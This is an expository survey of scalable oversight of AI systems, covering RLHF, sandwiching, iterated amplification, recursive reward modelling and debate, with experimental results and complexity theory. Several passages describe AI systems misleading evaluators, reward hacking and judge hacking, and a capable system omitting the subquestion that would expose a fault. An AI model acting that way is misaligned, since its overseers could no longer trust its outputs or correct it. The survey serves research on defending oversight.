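# Scalable human oversight of AI systems and the limits of supervising complex reasoning

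## Why it is hard to supervise work one could not do

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that outperform their overseer at the task in question. The overseer is the person or trusted model that evaluates the system's work. The problem barely arises when a company trains a chatbot to write short emails, because anyone who reads the language can tell a good email from a bad one, but it does arise when a company trains a system to write software on a large scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

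Later work usually traces the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who saw the problem mainly as the time that evaluation takes. Their running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to maximise something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues proposed a variant of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In their variant, the robot receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward, and under what conditions.

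This remedy assumes that the careful verdict is right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. Surveys such as *AI Alignment* (2023) list both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the work as difficulties. The distinction matters because a bigger budget buys more hours of review, which help only if the reviewer reaches the right answer.

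### How verdicts become a training signal

Overseers' mistakes can affect more than the answer under review, because developers also train models on the verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, so that it can score answers nobody will read. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

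Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rankers with an AI judge, often given a written list of principles to apply. This saves labour but still depends on human judgement. Burns and colleagues noted in 2023 that Constitutional AI, an early RLAIF scheme, still used an initial phase of RLHF. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgements at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing AI systems.

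Systematic errors in judging do more harm than random ones. The score of an answer is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the judge's error. If E is pure noise, it tends to average out over thousands of comparisons. If E depends on some feature of the answer, such as a confident tone, the reward model learns that dependence too. Training can then raise S through E just as well as through Q, because the procedure doesn't distinguish between them. On hard problems, where Q is difficult to improve, a more confident tone may well be the easier way to raise the score.

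People make many systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws of reasoning and moral blind spots. Better working conditions would reduce some of these, but they would help less with what Voudouris and colleagues call expertise-limited verification, where even an attentive and fair-minded judge does not know enough. The judge may also not see everything that matters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that what the human sees is sometimes not enough to determine whether an output is desirable. Two outputs that look identical to the judge then receive the same reward, however different their consequences.

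Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the intended task better. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. In another of their examples, the designers notice that cleaning goes well when the robot uses a lot of bleach, so they reward it for using bleach, and it pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Exploiting a judge's errors is called judge hacking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the limiting case, in which annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones. RLHF then trains a model to sound truthful, and whether it also becomes truthful is a matter of luck.

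*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a fairly standard training pipeline. The researchers trained models with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether the models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and 18.3 per cent on the programming problems. These figures may not carry over to present systems, because the models were older and the reviewers had little time. The more durable finding is that RLHF made the models misleading without anyone intending it.

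RLHF can still work well when overseers are competent. Burns and colleagues call it very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. The question is which tasks meet that condition.

### Checking is often easier than producing

People can often judge work that they could not have done. A bilingual editor who grades a translation can do the task herself and compare, but someone who has given up on a sudoku can still check a completed grid by examining its rows, columns and boxes and comparing it with the printed clues. Similarly, a small program can check a formal proof by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A mathematician who would never have found the proof can then rely on it, provided that the formal statement expresses the theorem she cares about. But some work, such as a million lines of code, is beyond what an overseer can do or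 check unaided.

A completed sudoku or formal proof is easy to check because it contains all the evidence needed to verify it. Producing one means searching through a huge number of candidates, while checking involves only one. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

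But plenty of work comes without such evidence. In software, one input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires an argument that covers every input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that checking systems against formal specifications quickly becomes computationally hard, which limits the prospect of a general procedure for certifying AI systems under open-ended conditions. The paper concedes that many restricted properties may still be easy to verify, which is important because an overseer does not need to verify everything about every system.

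Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning they have no specification to check against and no agreed or automatic test of success. Judging a research plan is one example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness. It warns that if AI systems carry out safety research and their results contain systematic errors that nobody detects, people could rely on the results and deploy a dangerous system.

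Hard tasks also need better checks than easy ones. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 1 per cent of incorrect ones. If a system is right half the time, then out of 10,000 answers the check passes 5,000 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. If the system is right only once in a thousand attempts, the check passes 10 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong. Training on them would mostly reward whatever allowed wrong answers to pass.

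Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has information that they are wrong. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore use AI to help humans with oversight, which they call amplified oversight. AISI describes the idea behind such methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable.

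### Building an artificial gap

Any method meant to achieve this needs testing. To check whether a judge (the person or model that gives the verdict in an oversight procedure) reached the right answer, researchers need the ground truth, the known correct answer. But oversight matters most on questions where nobody has it. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and put the judge at a disadvantage to the AI system. They have three main ways of creating this disadvantage, and often combine them.

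One way to create a gap between judge and expert in an experiment is to withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The participants who argued over the answer had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short excerpts. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. However, the judge could have closed this gap by reading the story, and always had some solid evidence because the excerpts were guaranteed to be verbatim. Someone supervising advanced mathematics may have every page in front of them and still not follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) criticise the approach on these grounds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*,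 and expect future gaps to extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

Some researchers study this problem by using a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. Language models are cheap and fast, which let Kenton and colleagues run nine tasks with about five million model calls. But a small model and a tired person may both be wrong 40 per cent of the time on different questions and for different reasons, and a strong model would learn different tricks depending on which one it was trained against. Burns and colleagues raise this concern too. They also worry that today's models learned from human text, which already contains human-level performance on the test tasks, so it may be artificially easy to draw out the models' knowledge. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out.

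*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that weaker models can be poor substitutes for human judges. In the study, people and weaker models judged debates in which two AI systems argued against each other. The people became more accurate, while the models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. The study covered only one set of topics and one set of models, but its results make it hard to draw conclusions about people from experiments that use only model judges.

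The remaining option is to recruit non-experts as judges. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public is unlikely to know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges recruited this way have human biases and really do lack expertise. They may also know more than the experimenters suppose, or firmly hold false beliefs, so Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's view beforehand and arranged for about half to start out wrong. But such a study covers only questions that some human expert can already answer, so it cannot show how people cope with an argument that no expert can follow.

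### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a general research design, called sandwiching, that uses the gap between experts and non-experts. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts, so that the model sits between the two groups. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can use any technique they like, but not help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts assess how well the non-experts did.

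Bowman and colleagues, who ran an early experiment in a simplified form, illustrate the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated research and uninformed talk from social media. A group of people without medical training would try to get it to give only appropriate advice. They could not consult a clinician or the literature, but clinicians would mark the result afterwards.

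This is a test of oversight only if the experts are excluded. If their judgements leak into the process, the non-experts no longer stand in for people supervising a system whose judgement no human can beat. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working on the model until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, researchers learn from the experts how often the non-experts were wrong to be satisfied, and improve the technique. The aim is a technique that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because a truly superhuman system will have no outer loop, as no expert will be able to check the results.

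Researchers have since relaxed the design. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to a fixed model without retraining it, and used existing answer keys in place of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the scheme to "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and the system builds it. The user cannot specify everything in advance or verify the result, and the expert evaluator does not help build the software.

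Sandwiching requires tasks that experts can still judge better than the model, and there are fewer of these as models improve. It also treats the experts' judgment as the standard, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for a moral question, where experts and laypeople can disagree without either being mistaken.

### What to compare a method with

A judge's accuracy under an oversight method means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but gets no help. Any oversight method ought to beat that. If the experimenters have withheld a text from the judge, they can also measure the judge's accuracy with the text, which sets a more demanding standard.

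Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one of two answers and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one human faces one expert who may not be trustworthy. In practice, a model trained with RLHF may be right far more than half the time, and nobody instructs it to defend falsehoods.

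Whether the adviser is assigned an answer or picks its own has a large effect on the judge's measured accuracy. A judge who believes whatever the adviser says scores 50 per cent if the adviser is assigned the right answer half the time. In open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer, the same judge scores 90 per cent if the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard assigned consultancy as a weak baseline, and say that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over direct answering. A more persuasive adviser makes the baseline even weaker. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

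Some studies compare debate with tougher versions of consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy, in which the judge reads two advisers' cases side by side, one for each answer. The advisers never respond to each other, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from refutation.

Consultancy is artificial, but it is close to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

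To express how much a method helps, many studies report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues defined for experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the weak supervisor's performance, "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when trained on the ground truth, and "method" is the strong model's performance when trained only on the weak supervisor's labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the method 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the method did no better than the weak supervisor, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. A negative PGR means that it did worse than the weak supervisor.

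The ratio does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 88, 89 and 90 also give 0.5, but one point of noise could move that result to 0 or 1, so researchers should always report the three raw scores with the ratio. The formula also requires a ceiling, which researchers can measure only on tasks where they already have the right answers.

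## Amplification and the division of hard questions into easier ones

Amplification means building a stronger overseer by splitting a hard question into easier ones and giving a person AI assistants to help answer them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A snap judgement would probably be poor, and the results would not be known for about ten years. But a person can ask narrower questions, such as what each design would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and what might go wrong. The question of cost divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption. If AI assistants can answer the narrow questions, the person only has to weigh the answers.

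### The training cycle

Iterated amplification uses the stronger overseer to train a better assistant, and then repeats the process. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. One cycle goes as follows:

1. H takes a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, which can depend on the first answer, and continues up to a fixed number.
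3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train X to produce H's final answer directly from the question, without the intermediate steps.
5. The improved X becomes the assistant for the next cycle.

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X has learned to answer, and X learns to copy those answers too. Each cycle adds one level of splitting to what X has already learned, so a single answer from X can replace a deep tree of subquestions that nobody has ever worked through. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

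Training X takes far more examples than one person could supply, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. This second model generates the data that X learns from.

How H combines the parts is the only standard for the answers, which nobody ever scores against ground truth. In the transport example, H has to decide how far a lower cost justifies worse service for some passengers, and X is supposed to learn that value judgement along with the skill of answering.

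### The inductive argument

The argument for trusting the final model resembles a proof by induction, a comparison that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) draw for a closely related scheme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In the first cycle of amplification, X learns only from answers that H gave unaided, so X is about as trustworthy as H on those questions. If X is trustworthy after some number of cycles, H can split a question, get reliable help with the parts and combine the results, so their joint answers are trustworthy too. X learns to imitate those answers, so it is still trustworthy after the next cycle. By induction, X remains trustworthy after any number of cycles, even when H could no longer check its answers alone.

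This argument requires only that H reliably answer easy questions, choose subquestions and combine answers. Any systematic error H makes enters at every level of the tree.

The method also requires that splitting questions helps. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption: a person coordinating several copies of X must do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them. As evidence, they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and they expect copies of a model to be easier to manage than employees, who have conflicting preferences and office politics. The copies have that advantage only if training has given X no aims of its own, which is one of the properties the induction must preserve from one cycle to the next.

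The imitation step can also introduce errors, because X may match the joint answers on its training questions but answer other questions incorrectly. The training questions therefore have to cover the questions people care about and every kind of subquestion that comes up in answering them.

The last assumption is that errors do not grow. Unlike a mathematical property, which either holds or doesn't, trustworthiness comes in degrees. If each cycle kept 99 per cent of the reliability of the one before, 20 cycles would leave about 82 per cent. Leike and colleagues say their version of the argument depends on a bound on accumulated error, and they list whether such a bound exists as an open question.

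### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses AI assistants to help evaluate outcomes, whereas amplification uses them to work out answers. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train an agent on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third's, and so on.

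One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every novel in full. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the user uses this help to judge the novel. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and developers can train the assistants in the same way.

Amplification trains X to reproduce the conclusions of H and the assistants, so X can only learn answers that they managed to put together. An agent trained by recursive reward modelling can write its novel in a way that the user and the assistants would never have thought of, as long as they recognise that the result is good. Recursive reward modelling therefore relies on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions,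 where the bare answer gives the user nothing to check. They think evaluation becomes easier than production again if the user also demands an explanation.

This freedom makes omissions more dangerous. If the evaluation ignores some aspect of the work, the agent may change that aspect in any way that raises its reward. A novelist agent that nobody checks for plagiarism could learn to plagiarise. The user also does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage and has to rely more on the assistants.

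The two schemes overlap in practice. Leike and colleagues describe theirs as a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would use the amplified overseer to supply a reward. Debate, another proposal from 2018, uses the same tree, but the two sides argue only about the branches on which they disagree.

### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the system saw a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, one can ask for its position after 20, and then ask where an item in that position would be after 20 more. The splitting continues until each question covers a single shuffle, and the system could look up the answer.

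X, the model trained by amplification, learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. However, a short program played the part of H, the human who splits the questions. The experiment showed that amplification training can be stable without the correct answers, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it did not test whether people can split real questions.

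The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an experiment with human judges as part of its work on factored cognition, the idea of breaking cognitive work into small pieces that are easier to check and automate. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the case, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The whole claim was rejected if the judges' pooled estimate for any step was too low.

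Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose how to pool the judgements after seeing the data, and three other ways gave 67, 59 and 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. With only 49 claims, this is weak evidence that people can evaluate an argument in pieces.

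Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried splitting on a more realistic task, training versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Reviewers compared alternative summaries at each level, and the researchers trained the model on their preferences. The reviewers did not have to read the book, because they judged each higher-level summary against the summaries directly below it. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

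For the final evaluation, the researchers paid people to read whole books. These readers gave more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average the model still scored well below human writers. Its summaries often read like lists of events. Training on the upper levels was also disappointing, since a model trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Current models can read a novel in one go and don't need this method to summarise it, but the experiment addressed the problem of the reviewer's limited time, which remains.

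### How errors accumulate

The whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level ended up at the top. To see how quickly mistakes can accumulate, suppose that H splits a question into three, then splits each of those into three, and so on for four levels. The tree then has 3⁴ = 81 leaves, the questions at the bottom. If each leaf has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent.

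Someone also has to combine three answers at each of 40 points in the tree. If 1 per cent of those steps go wrong as well, the chance of a faultless tree falls to 0.99¹²¹, about 30 per cent. For all 81 leaves to be right 95 per cent of the time, the error rate per leaf would have to be about 1 in 1,600.

These figures are based on the assumption that one wrong leaf makes the final answer wrong. This is true of a proof in which every step is necessary, but less so of the transport example, where a small mistake about maintenance costs may not change which design is better.

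Redundancy can correct independent errors. Suppose three copies of X answer each leaf, which is a yes-or-no question, and the majority wins. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. All 81 leaves are then answered correctly about 98 per cent of the time, but this requires three times as many answers from X.

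But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the 1 per cent error rate comes from mistakes that every copy makes, perhaps because the training data contained a popular misconception. Then 0.5 per cent of leaves will be wrong no matter how many copies vote, and the chance of getting all 81 right cannot exceed 0.995⁸¹, about 67 per cent. If the copies share all of their errors, the chance stays at 44 per cent even with voting.

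Using a different model for a second opinion may not help much. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet, Google's Gemini and groups of human raters on safety-related questions. The correlation between errors was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between models and people, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means they occurred on the same questions. A person therefore gave a more independent check than another company's model.

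People also make the same errors as each other. At least four judges assessed each step in Ought's experiment, but they were inclined to believe what they read. Their average estimate of the probability that a claim was true was usually above 50 per cent, even for claims the experts had written to be false. Adding more judges would have given a more precise measure of that bias but would not have removed it.

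Reviewers can catch some inherited mistakes by checking the source. In the book experiment, reviewers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so a faithful summary of an inaccurate summary could earn full marks. Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers consult the book when the inputs look confused or contradictory. This would catch some errors that voting misses, but it would use up part of the time saved by splitting the task.

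### Can understanding come in parts?

The main objection to amplification is that some understanding cannot be assembled from parts seen separately, even if every part is correct. Wu and colleagues imagine a novel in which small details in many chapters suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary, which is built from the chapter summaries, misses a major theme of the book.

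A single part can also be misread without its context. A model that saw only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* reported a proposal of marriage because a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. Ought's judges had similar trouble with a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations described the characters as "kids" and "brats", and no short quotation could capture the evidence that they were adults, because it was scattered through the review.

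Christiano and colleagues have a partial reply. They accept that solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but splitting is used only to generate the training data, and the trained model can treat the problem as a whole. This answers the complaint that splitting is clumsy but doesn't solve the problem of the missing theme, because X learns to imitate the answers that splitting produced. If those answers never mention the resentment, X isn't trained to mention it either.

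A better reply is that the book experiment split the work badly. A fixed program cut up the text, and the model did the same thing with every passage. In iterated amplification, H can choose each subquestion based on earlier answers. After learning that a marriage collapses in the last chapter, H could ask whether each earlier passage contains any sign of resentment. The answers could include details too small for a summary, though H has to suspect the theme before asking about it. Wu and colleagues agree that a learned way of splitting the work might help, but they doubt that it would solve everything.

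A defender could add that people who spend years mastering a subject also work in short stretches, each building on the last. But they remember much that they never write down, whereas amplification passes on only the written subanswers.

Recent experiments suggest that the benefit of splitting up questions depends on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and attempted each one. People then answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80 per cent, and the model combined the results. In amplification, by contrast, a person splits the question and a new model is trained on the answers. The researchers tested their method on fewer than 200 questions, chosen because the model was unsure of them. People's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual search questions,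 25 on long reading-comprehension questions and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions. It did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model divided each conversation by subject matter, so no subtask involved judging whether the AI in the conversation was acting deceptively.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini state the overall objective and explain how each subtask contributed to it. With this help, groups of raters were right on 64.5 per cent of nearly 4,000 questions, against 62.5 per cent without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was only 21.8 per cent with help, against 36.2 per cent without. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy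 was probably lower with help because people were mostly reviewing the model's work. On a test of cultural knowledge, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that relying on humans to divide up tasks is hard to scale to complex ones. It proposes training a stronger AI to divide complex tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge. The overseer would then have to trust the division as well as the answers. A capable system could leave out the one subquestion that would expose a fault, and all the remaining parts would pass. Leike and colleagues saw a similar risk in recursive reward modelling and suggested training another agent to point out what a proposed division omits.

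## What debate can prove with a limited judge

Debate requires a verdict only on the point that two AI systems still dispute, whereas amplification requires a reliable answer to every subquestion in the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

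Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results, as AlphaZero did with the board game Go. Nobody tells either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. After training, the developers can use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can no longer change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good counterargument to Alaska.

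This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. But because strong opponents chose that path, it is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess professional Go moves can still learn something about which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins.

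Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. But self-play will train debaters to lie about any kind of question for which the claim is false. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

### A test with handwritten digits

Their own test used images, because the language models of 2018 could not hold a useful debate. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 48.2 per cent of the time from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4 per cent from six. In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. A player could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport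 them.

Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 85.2 per cent with four pixels and 88.9 per cent with six, even when the liar chose the most effective false digit. However, the liar had to name that digit at the start. When the liar was free to change digits and won if the judge made any wrong guess, accuracy was only 59.7 per cent with four pixels and 74.4 per cent with six.

The players searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, rather than learning to debate. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect play achieves against a fixed judge, not whether training would lead there. The successful lies were mostly about eights and nines. Players could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for instance, probably because they could reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have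 a line.

### Halving a disagreement

A weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,300, but Alice says it is 51,400. The judge could add up the whole list but wants to avoid that work.

The judge asks Alice for the sum of each half of the list. Her two figures must add up to 51,400, so at least one is false. Say she gives 25,100 for the first half, which is correct, and 26,300 for the second, which is 100 too high. Bob points to the second half. Alice now has to split 26,300 between two quarters of the list, and Bob again points to a false figure. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds it contains one number. Alice says that entry 700 is 153. The judge looks it up, finds 53, and declares Bob the winner.

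The judge has checked ten small additions and looked at one entry. Alice could have put the error somewhere else or spread it over many entries, but if two halves add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. If her total had been right and she had answered honestly, every figure would have been right and Bob would have lost no matter which halves he chose. A list of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds.

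### From a list of numbers to PSPACE

The same trick works for far larger problems. Computer scientists usually consider a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be very long, because a machine with m bits of memory can pass through as many as 2ᵐ different states.

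Counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ is a problem of this kind. There are about 10³⁰ numbers, but a computer can check them one at a time, remembering only its place and the running count. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and then for each half, and Bob points to a half whose count is false. They repeat this with that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether it is prime, which takes only polynomial time.

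For a general computation, Alice states what the machine's memory contains halfway through the run. Bob says whether the error lies before or after that point. Repeating this m times narrows a run of 2ᵐ steps to a single step, which the judge checks against the machine's rules. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

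Their proof writes the debate as a formula. If q is the question, H is the judge, and x and y are the statements of Alice and Bob, then Alice can win exactly when

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Alice has a winning strategy if she can make an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge decides for her. If neither debater makes a statement, the judge can decide only problems solvable in polynomial time. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, debate can decide the problems in NP, because she can supply a solution, such as a completed sudoku, for the judge to check. Allowing polynomially many turns extends this to PSPACE.

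A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted system can prove any PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time judge without a second debater, if the judge questions it cleverly enough. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this method requires a mathematically precise problem. The theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, meaning something that returns answers without revealing how it reaches them. In human oversight of AI, the relevant black box is human judgement, and debate between two competing systems can handle computations that consult it.

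Debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that this may not be realistic. They show how a single system can prove the results of some computations that consult a black box. Their method works if corrupting a small fraction of the black box's answers would not change the result, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure. When the black box stands for people's opinions, its answers probably don't have such a structure, so the first condition looks more useful for oversight.

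### The cost of being honest

The PSPACE result limits the judge's time but not the debaters'. This hardly matters in the dispute over 1,024 numbers, because Bob can add up the list himself. To debate the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, he has to know which of Alice's counts is false, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰ it would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish, so a real Bob would lose to a lie that he could refute if he had the unlimited time the theorem assumes.

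Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. It applies to a task that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. The task might be drafting a contract, where a person has to interpret every clause. One debater, Alice, writes out all T steps. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person if it involves human judgement.

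To state the theorem, they describe a protocol by three quantities: the running time of an honest debater, the running time of the judge, and the number of times the judge consults human judgement. If each question put to a person is l bits long, any problem that a machine can decide in T steps has a protocol with costs

(O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1))

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". An honest debater therefore does little more work than solving the problem once. The judge's time grows only with the logarithm of T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow at all. The honest debater wins every time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For a task of a million steps, T log T is about 20 million, and the judge asks a person about one step.

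This efficiency limits the theorem to a smaller class of problems, those for which a patient person could, in principle, have checked the whole written record. No known method of counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ meets this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict very accurately what a person would say about any step, because an honest debater needs those predictions to do the work and find errors.

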